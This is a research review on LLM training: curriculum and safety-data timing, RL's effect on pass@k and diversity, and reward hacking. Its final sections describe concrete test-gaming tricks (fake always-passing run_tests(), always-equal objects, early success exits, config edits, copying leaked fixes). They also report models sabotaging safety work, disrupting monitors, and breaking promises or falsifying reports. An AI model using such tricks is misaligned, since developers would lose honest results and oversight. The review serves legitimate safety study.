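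The team measured loss on mathematics text, not whether the model could solve problems. In most of the runs where the low rate didn't interfere, a lower loss on mathematics came with a higher loss on web text. Better scheduling may therefore make a model stronger in one subject but somewhat weaker in others.

A developer's own experiment supports this. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the share of curated data over the last 10% of training. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, this produced the best benchmark average of the four combinations tried, 38.10. With a cosine schedule, it scored slightly below the same schedule without the extra curated data. The report conjectures that the model needs time to adapt to new data and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this. If the peak rate is 0.001 and the final rate 0.0001, as in the report's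 comparison of schedules, a cosine schedule averages about 11% of its peak over the last tenth of the run. A straight-line decay over the same steps averages 55%, so the curated data would have about five times as much effect on the weights.

The best place for high-quality data is sometimes before the end of a run, even when the loss is dropping fastest at the end. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) proposes a way to find the best place. After a run has finished, the developer measures the final model's loss on each batch it trained on. A low loss means that the model has retained that batch well. In 610-million-parameter models, high-quality data helped most when it was placed at the point in training where this loss had been lowest.

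### Starting safety data at 0%, 20% or 60%

Web text contains harmful material, such as instructions for crimes. A developer can remove it before pretraining, or keep it in a form that teaches the model why it is harmful. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tests the second approach, starting it at different points in pretraining.

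They used data and methods from a 2025 study by Maini and colleagues. In that study, a language model rewrote harmful passages to keep the useful facts but explain the danger. The most harmful passages became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. A special tag marked harmful passages, with a 5% chance of appearing at each position. The model being trained learned to predict this tag like any other token.

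Sam and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%, and the models saw only safe text until then. Models in the 100% condition saw only safe text for the whole run. They also trained a set of models without the tags.

They tested each model with two ways of generating text. Ordinary sampling picks each token from the ten most likely. SafeBeam generates ten candidate continuations at once and regularly discards the half most likely to be followed by the harmful tag.

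The researchers mainly measured the share of harmful requests that each model complied with. For base models, they gave the beginning of a harmful text and checked whether the model would continue it. They then put every model through the same instruction tuning, which included some examples of refusals, and tested it on four standard sets of harmful requests. They tested the models again after one pass of fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Earlier work had found that training on harmless data like this can weaken refusals. Finally, they tried GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply when added to a request.

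| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, the base model that had seen only safe text was the least safe. A model trained without harmful material apparently doesn't learn to avoid it. The timing of the safety data mattered most after fine-tuning on mathematics, but the paper is inconsistent about which starting point was best. The text of the results gives 20%, a figure caption groups 0% with 20%, and the abstract gives a range of 20% to 60%, so 20% is the only value common to all three.

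Introducing safety data early did not visibly reduce capability. The average over seven benchmarks was 37.2% for the 0% start, 36.7% for 20%, 35.6% for 60% and 36.1% for safe text only. Models that started early also refused slightly fewer harmless requests under ordinary sampling.

Sam and colleagues suggest that delaying safety data helps under ordinary sampling because the model first forms stable representations of language and the world. Earlier safety data might interfere with this and leave the model with only shallow rules. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it. Their capability results don't fit it very well, since interference with basic learning should have lowered the scores of the model that received safety data early.

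Their explanation for SafeBeam has more support. The method works only if the model predicts the tag accurately, and a model that sees the tag from the beginning has more practice predicting it. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell safe from harmful text using a model's internal activations, and it did best on models that had seen tagged data from the start. But this is a correlation, and it doesn't explain why SafeBeam did better against the GCG attack with a later start.

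The comparison also mixes timing with quantity. Safety data was part of the mix for 600 billion, 480 billion and 240 billion tokens of training in the three models. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data didn't consistently produce safer models, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. That is reasonable, but an intermediate amount could be best for reasons unrelated to timing. The error bars cover only the variation from resampling answers, so they don't show whether the start times would rank in the same order if the models were pretrained again.

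### Early and late alignment data in other experiments

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, controlled the quantity of data more carefully. They wrote a constitution, a document listing the values an assistant should have. A separate model then wrote short first-person comments applying those values to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. The researchers trained one 3-billion-parameter model with the comments spread throughout its 500 billion tokens, and another with the same comments only in the final phase, when the learning rate was falling. Both models then went through the same post-training.

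Early comments improved the model's values more than late comments did. On a test of moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the model with early comments chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments. For two smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the difference was only about 4 points. Late comments protected at least as well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Minder and colleagues measured values from the probabilities the models gave to multiple-choice answers, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

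The benefit on dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers expressed the same values in the same way as the comments.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found much less advantage in starting early. They added invented documents about AI systems behaving well to the training of 6.9-billion-parameter models, then asked the models to choose between an acceptable and an unacceptable action. After post-training, the model that had seen these documents throughout training chose the unacceptable action 13.2% of the time. A model that saw about a tenth as many, all in an extra billion tokens at the end of training before post-training, chose it 15.2% of the time. In base models, the late documents had the larger effect. Only one model was trained per condition, so the two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

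The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Tice and colleagues reset it at the start of midtraining, whereas Minder and colleagues added the late comments while it was decaying. If models learn less from data when the learning rate is low, the low rate put the late comments at a disadvantage unrelated to their timing. Neither team tested this. The tests also differ, since most of the questions in one study resembled its training documents and the dilemmas in the other did not.

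The evidence on later fine-tuning is also mixed. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the models with early comments kept their lead on values. But all of the models became easy to jailbreak, with success rates on one set of harmful requests rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. This result conflicts with the finding by Sam and colleagues that timing matters most after harmless fine-tuning. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning did little damage whether the safety comments were added in both pretraining and post-training or only in post-training. But fine-tuning on harmful data quickly erased what the model had learned only in post-training.

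*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports a similar advantage for early exposure to data unrelated to safety. Its models benefited from seeing specialist text during pretraining, and replaying old data during later training did not make up for missing that early exposure.

### Runs that end before the late data

None of these teams stopped a run before its late-stage data, so the effects of doing so can only be inferred. The gaps would probably be uneven. A model that was due to train on mathematics and code in the last phase would be weaker in those subjects than its general knowledge suggests, and it would also miss the learning-rate decay. If its developer had planned to introduce safety data at 60% of the run but stopped at 50%, the model would have seen only safe text, the condition that produced the least safe base model under ordinary sampling.

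Post-training could probably restore refusals more easily than values. When Minder and colleagues added 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data, the jailbreak rate stayed near 2%. Raising the share of safety examples in post-training from zero to 60% had little effect on values. A model whose training stops early keeps what it learned at the beginning. If values depend mainly on early data and refusals on late data, stopping early would mostly weaken refusals, which are easier to restore.

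If a developer knows in time that a run must end early, bringing the late data forward is better than dropping it. For a model like Olmo 3, the late phases make up less than 4% of the tokens. The experiments on joint schedules suggest starting these phases while the learning rate is still high and leaving room for a short decay afterwards.

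## How longer reinforcement learning changes the problems a model can solve

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes near the end of training, and a developer short of time can stop it early and still have a working model. More RL generally makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems it previously couldn't solve even with many attempts, and several have found that it leaves the model unable to solve some problems it previously could. Nearly all their evidence comes from RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer.

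### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the average share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for that problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Two models with the same pass@1 of 50% can differ in pass@k. A model with an even chance of solving every problem has a pass@8 of 1 − 0.5^8, or 99.6%, while a model that always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@8 of 50%.

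Researchers can't observe p, so they make n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones and use this estimate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of ten attempts are correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The formula averages over every possible set of five attempts, so its estimate depends less on luck than one from a single set of five.

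With a large k, pass@k roughly measures the range of problems a model can solve at all. It doesn't measure reliability, which is whether the model succeeds every time on the same task.

### Higher pass@1, lower pass@256

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning (RL). With one attempt per problem, the RL models did better in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its RL version by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem.

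The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. All scores are percentages.

| RL steps | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps raised test pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.4. Stopping after a third of the run would have kept about four fifths of the pass@1 gain and avoided most of the pass@256 loss.

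Yue and colleagues also compared which of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a model could solve before and after RL. It solved 23 before and 19 after, and all 19 were among the original 23. They concluded that RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but doesn't add new ones. Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, raised pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) at every k they tested.

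A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and more attempts mean more lucky guesses. To check for this, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. Guessing is even less of a concern in programming, where an answer must pass a set of tests, and the programming results followed the same pattern.

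### Prolonged RL

A team at NVIDIA reached a different conclusion in 2025 with a method called ProRL (prolonged RL). The team argued that earlier runs had stopped before new abilities could develop, and that longer training leads to new kinds of solution, according to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a model in the same series. NVIDIA started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model already distilled from a larger reasoning model, then trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

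Scores on programming problems suddenly dropped when the team extended the first run, so it trained in eight successive runs instead and changed the settings between them. A penalty kept the model's predictions close to those of a reference copy. When progress stalled or scores fell, the team replaced the reference with a recent version of the model and cleared the optimizer's memory of earlier steps. It also let unlikely tokens gain probability faster than usual, so that the model would keep trying different solutions.

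The paper reports average gains of 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from better formatting, since the starting model had often put its answers inside the wrong markers. The trained model made little progress on some of the harder kinds of puzzle. The reported gains are averages over single attempts, so they can't show whether the model became able to solve a wider range of problems.

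*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with *Scaling Up RL*, tested that range directly. The researchers gave each model thousands of attempts at most questions and recorded which questions it solved at least once before and after RL.

| RL model | Questions solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL version 2 (1.5B), mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 |
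| ProRL version 2 (1.5B), other tasks | 1,039 | 39 | 113 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B), all tasks | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

ProRL solved some questions that its starting model never had, most of them outside mathematics, but it lost the ability to solve more than three times as many. Much of its improvement was on problems that the starting model could already solve with enough attempts. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, for example, ProRL raised the first-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, but the starting model also solved all of them when given 2,048 attempts.

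Some of the losses may reflect less varied guessing rather than weaker reasoning. Wu and colleagues report that on AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of problems within 8,192 attempts and ProRL's first version solved 83.3%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing uniformly at random would have a 99.97% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 8,192 tries. A model whose wrong answers vary more therefore has an advantage when it gets that many attempts. This explanation doesn't apply to the programming results.

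Longer training also doesn't clearly increase the number of problems a model can solve. On two mathematics benchmarks, Wu and colleagues found that this number rose at intermediate checkpoints and then fell below its starting value.

### How RL treats rare solutions

Yao and colleagues offer a theory of why RL could narrow the range of solutions at first and widen it later. Suppose a model can choose between several approaches to a problem. In a simplified form of their formula, the expected push that training gives each approach is proportional to:

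probability of choosing it × (its success rate − the average success rate)

A model might have a familiar approach that succeeds 60% of the time, a poor one that succeeds 10% of the time, and a rare one that succeeds 90% of the time. The table shows how strongly RL raises or lowers the probability of each approach, both early in training and after the model has come to use the familiar one most of the time.

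| Approach | Early probability | Early push | Late probability | Late push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | +0.125 | 99.8% | +0.0002 |
| Poor | 49.9% | −0.125 | 0.1% | −0.0005 |
| Rare | 0.1% | +0.0005 | 0.1% | +0.0003 |

Early training favours the familiar approach by a factor of more than 200, because the model hardly ever tries the rare one. Later, the familiar approach is no better than average, so training reinforces the rare one more strongly. But this example assumes that the rare approach keeps its 0.1% share of attempts, when that share would shrink as the familiar approach grows. Even at 0.1%, the rare approach would appear in only about 1.6% of batches of 16 attempts. Longer RL can therefore widen the range of problems the model can solve if it still tries the rare approach occasionally, but can eliminate that approach if it doesn't.

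The theory fits the NVIDIA team's emphasis on keeping the model's attempts varied, but it doesn't predict how many steps a real model needs. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that models lost more solutions than they gained even in the prolonged runs.

### Loss of variety on unsolved problems

Training on one problem can also change how a model approaches another. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, demonstrated this with an RL method called GRPO, which compares each attempt with others at the same problem:

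advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attempts provide no training signal. A model's behavior on problems it has never solved should therefore change little, unless training on other problems affects it.

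Song and colleagues used reinforcement learning (RL) to train models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and counted how many training questions each had solved at least once. They compared this with the number the starting model solved in the same number of attempts without this training. The RL model was ahead at first but eventually fell behind. It also tried fewer different answers than the starting model on questions it hadn't yet solved. As it became more certain about the solved questions, it also became more certain of wrong answers to the unsolved ones.

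To counter this, the team added a bonus for rarely given answers. An answer the model had already given N times to a question earned 1/√N. One version subtracted 0.5 from this, so an answer earned a bonus until the model had given it four times and a penalty after that. Another version penalised repeated answers within a batch of attempts. Both improved accuracy and preserved more variety on nearly every measure, averaged over three random seeds.

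With ordinary GRPO, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did worse overall after 700 steps than after 100. Running RL for too long can evidently reduce first-attempt accuracy as well as variety.

### RL overtraining

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tried to identify which RL updates do this damage. Diversity collapse is a sharp fall in the variety of a model's answers, which they detect from falling pass@k at large k. RL overtraining is RL that continues after it has stopped widening the range of problems the model can solve. It differs from the catastrophic overtraining that Springer and colleagues found after long pretraining.

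Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes (epochs) through a set of about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem per epoch. Between epochs 5 and 20, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on separate validation problems stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, the average share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

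They explain this using a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is 1/8, pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)^256, or practically 1. More training on that problem may raise pass@1 but can't noticeably raise pass@256. By this reasoning, only problems with no success in eight attempts can still widen the range of problems the model can solve, yet most updates in ordinary RL go to problems it has already solved at least once. By the end of training, the model solved 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts.

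However, a single success in eight attempts is only weak evidence that p is near 1/8. A problem with p = 0.5% has about a 4% chance of being solved once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%. Problems with no successes also vary in p. Even if a problem's pass@256 is 99%, all eight attempts will fail about 87% of the time.

The starting model failed 265 of 976 test problems in all 256 attempts. After two epochs of reinforcement learning, the model solved 70 of those 265 at least once. By epoch 20, it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model could solve.

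Many of the 70 gains could be luck, because a problem may go from zero successes to one without any change in p. The team calculated that going from zero to five successes would be unlikely if p had not changed, but only three of the gains reached five. The losses are better supported, because the starting model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

Chen and colleagues also trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. Since it had no successful attempts to imitate, training could only make the failed ones less likely. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks, which supports their claim that RL can widen the range of problems a model can solve. The rise is easier to attribute to the choice of problems than the gains in the tracking experiment are.

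### Training less on solved problems

Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by the likely gain in pass@k from further training on it. Raising p, the chance of solving the problem in one attempt, by a small amount raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that amount. BBG averages this quantity over the values of p that are plausible given the number of successes in eight attempts. With k set to 16, the weight is 6.0 for no successes, 2.1 for one, 0.7 for two, 0.2 for three and zero for four or more.

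The table compares BBG with W-RF, which BBG builds on and which already reduces the reward for correct attempts. Each pair of figures is pass@1 and pass@256, in percent.

| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 |
| W-RF, 5 epochs | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 |
| W-RF, 10 epochs | 37.3 / 74.9 | 37.6 / 78.3 |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 |
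| BBG | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 |

BBG kept most of the improvement in pass@1 without lowering pass@256. It didn't noticeably widen the range of problems the model could solve on these benchmarks, since the 0.2-point gain on Minerva is less than one problem. But on AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three problems out of 30.

Stopping W-RF after five epochs was a simpler compromise. Compared with the full run, it lowered pass@1 by about 2 to 3 points but raised pass@256 by 3.7 points on OlympiadBench and 1.5 on Minerva. The five-epoch models were checkpoints from runs whose learning rate was scheduled to decay over 20 epochs, so a run planned for five epochs might give different results. Chen and colleagues trained each method only once, and only on mathematics.

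### Where OLMo 3 lost its variety

Other training stages besides RL also narrow a model's answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 15 tasks. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

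| Version | SFT | Preference tuning | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version, which reasons before answering, lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where its examples came from only two teacher models, and regained a little in RL. Instruct's SFT started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint and used examples from more sources, which restored about 40% of the lost diversity. Preference tuning then removed much of that gain. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that RL could add some diversity to the Think version because it had so little left to lose, whereas RL narrowed Instruct further.

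The diversity measure in this study also falls when a model stops giving varied wrong answers, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model can solve fewer problems. When the researchers counted only correct answers, between 57% and 64% of the fall remained in mathematics, but less than 10% remained on one set of programming problems. Every version solved 94 to 97% of school mathematics problems within 16 attempts. RL-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, kept its variety, but its first attempt was correct only 50 to 61% of the time, compared with 93% for Think.

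The comparison also shows that a developer can't judge the effect of RL by checking the finished model against the base model. Most of the variety that Think lost was gone before RL began, but that check would make it look like RL caused the loss.

### Stopping RL early or late

A short RL run may leave a model able to solve many problems but seldom on the first attempt. Before RL, Yue and colleagues' model solved 10% of the test problems in one attempt and 69% in 256 attempts. Chen and colleagues point out that some of the early gains from RL may also come from learning the expected answer format.

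A long reinforcement learning run can make a model lose solutions that it finds only occasionally. A developer who tracks only pass@1 won't notice this, because pass@1 can keep rising while pass@256 falls. The loss matters most when software can check many attempts and keep a correct one, or when the developer wants to use rare successes for further training. For a user who sees only one answer, the greater accuracy may be worth the loss.

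How many RL steps are too many probably depends on how often the model sees the same problems. With 128 problems per step, Yue and colleagues' run went through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Chen and colleagues' model had seen its problems five times when validation accuracy levelled off. NVIDIA used a much larger and more varied set of problems, along with repeated resets, so its results can't show the effect of extra length alone.

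The narrowing also appears in programming, science questions and visual reasoning. It is harder to assess in essays or advice, where pass@k has no clear meaning because no program can check whether an answer is correct. In creative writing, Karouzos and colleagues found that Think and Instruct lost 63% of the base model's diversity, yet a judging model chose their stories more than 97% of the time. On questions about contested values, Think lost 78%, and the missing variety may include legitimate points of view. Most of that loss came from SFT, so shortening RL would not prevent it.

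None of these studies tested a frontier model, and most of the problems required a single answer without tools or feedback. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL in which a model acts repeatedly and learns from the results might let the model find solutions it otherwise could not.

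## How conduct changes over a reinforcement-learning run

A model's score usually rises during RL because it solves more tasks. The score can also rise because the model learns to satisfy the grader without solving them, which is called reward hacking. Researchers who tested models at several points in a run found that hacking can start long after training begins, even while the model's real skill declines. Their results are mixed on whether hacking then affects the model's behavior on other tasks.

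### How a flawed grader teaches hacking

One of the training setups in *SimHack* (2026) shows the mechanism. The model wrote code for medium and hard programming problems, and each attempt earned:

reward = 0.5 × [the code compiles] + 3 × [the code passes the real tests or a weaker check]

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The prompt named run_tests() as the function that would evaluate the code, but did not include its definition. A model could write its own run_tests() that always passed, and the weaker check would run that version. A correct solution and a hack therefore both earned the full 3.5.

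Suppose that one of eight attempts at a problem solves it, one hacks it, and six compile but fail. The mean reward is 1.25. The solution and the hack each have an advantage of about +1.7 under the GRPO formula given earlier, so training reinforces them equally. If the problem is too hard for the model and only the hack succeeds, its advantage rises to about +2.6. The same trick also works on every problem, unlike a correct solution, which works on only one. Hacking can therefore grow quickly once a model finds a trick that works, but training can't reinforce a trick that the model never tries.

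Developers also leave such openings by accident. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training software agents, describes models that looked up the official fix for a bug in a project's Git history, its record of past changes. In other cases, the models found the code they were supposed to write in a leftover build folder and copied it. The researchers noticed this in early training and evaluation runs, removed the leaked code, and protected the test files so the models couldn't change them.

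Reward hacking doesn't always appear, even when researchers try to produce it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports no high rates of it in any RL run that was feasible to study. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that contained bugs but passed incomplete tests, and counting these as hacks overstates misconduct.

### From hacking to other misconduct

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. The models first learned about the hacks from invented documents or from the prompt, then went through RL in programming environments from Anthropic's production training. In the OpenAI paper *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) point out that the other misconduct,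 which included attempts to sabotage safety work, began at about the same point in training as the hacking.

Outsiders can't repeat that experiment exactly because they don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute built an open version in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two sizes of OLMo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model family, and released the resulting checkpoints.

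Their programming tests had three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to any other value, so that every comparison succeeds. It could exit with a success code before a test could fail. Or it could add a configuration file that changed how the testing software behaved.

In one set of runs, the prompt described these hacks and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack anyway under most settings. In another set, the prompt didn't mention the hacks, but the models had trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing them. Both OLMo models learned to hack with both random seeds, while neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the OLMo models misbehaved afterwards, in percent.

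| Run | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, seed 1 | 65 | 4 | 12.8 |
| OLMo 7B, seed 2 | 39 | 10 | 10.0 |
| OLMo 32B, seed 1 | 25 | 9 | 6.3 |
| OLMo 32B, seed 2 | 15 | 15 | 5.7 |

The colleague test accounts for much of the first run's average, which would be 2.4% without it. That run's increase is also hard to attribute to hacking, because a control model that went through the same RL with the loopholes closed also drifted slightly towards misconduct. In the larger OLMo model, the increase over the control was clearer, but training on the documents had already raised misconduct before RL began. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the hacking was consistent but spread inconsistently to other behaviour.

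The researchers tracked misconduct through all the saved checkpoints in only one run. In the others, they chose a checkpoint from just after hacking peaked, so the results don't show whether misconduct would have kept growing with more steps. In some longer runs, the reward collapsed to nearly zero, and with further training the model learned to hack again, more robustly than before. The researchers have no explanation for this unexpected pattern. A developer who tested only during the collapse might conclude that the hacking had gone away.

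The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable guide to what it would submit. In two pairs of runs, a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model led to more cases in which the model reasoned about an honest solution and then submitted a hack.

### Signs that come before open hacking

If hacking appears late in a run, an earlier warning would help developers. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for one while training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen programming model. They based the reward on an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes, and used a complete set, which had no influence on training, to measure whether the programs worked.

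The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. The step-100 checkpoint was therefore much better at programming than the final model, although its reward was lower. Between the honest phase and the hacking phase, many of the model's programs passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones.

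Beigi and colleagues suspected that before the model hacks often, it learns to judge whether a solution is correct, predict whether the grader will accept it, and explain how to exploit cases where the two differ. They call the combination of these three abilities PRIME.

To track these abilities, the researchers showed every checkpoint the same set of problems with finished solutions, some honest and some hacked. They asked the checkpoint one question about each ability, without telling it how the solution had scored. Two other language models rated the answers from 0 to 5, and human annotators agreed with the averaged ratings on 92% of the examples they checked. The researchers also looked for internal activations that accompanied high ratings. The table gives the training step at which each ability passed a fixed threshold.

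| Ability or behaviour | In activations | In answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting what the grader accepts | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the grader | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began only at about step 164, the first point at which at least a quarter of attempts were hacks in two evaluations in a row.

The model also described hacks differently as training progressed. In its reasoning, it treated 82% of a fixed set of hacked programs as correct solutions at step 40, but only 14% at step 200, when it acknowledged in 74% of cases that the program was wrong. An early hack can therefore be a mistake about the task, while later hacks are more often knowing exploits. The reasoning the model wrote during training omitted about a third of the exploits it could explain when asked directly.

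For forecasting, the researchers combined the ratings into one score:

score at step t = share of hacked examples rated at least 4 on all three abilities

They then took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began and grouped them by this score and by how often the model was already hacking. Each cell shows the hacking rate 20 steps later.

| Combined score now | Hacking now: under 5% | Hacking now: 5 to 15% | Hacking now: 15 to 30% |
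|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

One checkpoint that rarely hacked but had a high score later hacked more than another that already hacked often but had a low score, so their current hacking rates alone would have ranked them in the wrong order. On average, the combined score passed 35% about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

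A developer would find this warning harder to use than it appears from the table. Building the set of examples requires known hacks and a complete set of tests, and a developer who had both could often repair the grader instead. The activation measure also could not have warned anyone earlier in the same run, because the researchers found the relevant directions in the step-200 checkpoint, after hacking had become established. It might still help in a later run of a similar model.

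The three directions in the model's activations seem to contribute to hacking. When the researchers removed them, the model's hacking rate fell by 26 percentage points, while its accuracy on ordinary programming fell only from 61% to 59%. However, ordinary failures became more common.

They also copied the model at about step 180, when 40% of its attempts were hacks, and continued training the copies with different rewards. Closing two of the three loopholes moved the hacking to the one that remained. Rewarding only success on the complete tests cut hacking to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the combined score stayed above 70%. The model retained the ability to hack, and when the flawed tests returned after 80 steps, sustained hacking took 22 steps to return, compared with 164 to appear the first time.

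The score also tracked misconduct outside programming, with a correlation of 0.87 across checkpoints, and it rose about 45 steps before the misconduct did. Both measures increase during training, so the correlation can't establish that one causes the other. Beigi and colleagues present the score as a possible warning sign, not a full explanation.

### An early and a late checkpoint of o3

A model that does what its developer wants and one that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, researchers at Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, changed what a model had learned about its grader and measured how much the model's behaviour changed (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

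Researchers used checkpoints from a run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned each copy on a different set of invented articles, memos and similar documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses the two.

The test works only if the documents give the grader and the developer conflicting preferences. If the documents described only the grader's preferences, a model that wanted to please its developer might infer that the developer shared them. The documents also never describe how an AI model behaved, because the copies might imitate the description. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might recognise the prompt as a test.

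The copies then attempted a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. They could keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The table shows how often they broke it, and each figure is based on about 300 samples.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
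| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Switching the documents roughly doubled the odds that the early checkpoint would break its promise, but multiplied the odds for the late checkpoint by nearly 70. With 300 samples per figure, sampling error is far too small to explain the difference. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

Both checkpoints often broke the promise before they trained on any documents. The late checkpoint's rate of breaking it stayed close to its original level when the documents favoured completion, while the early checkpoint's rate fell well below its original level under both sets of documents. The researchers suspect that all the documents made honesty more prominent. The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew during RL, and the late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it had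 learned that honesty was rewarded.

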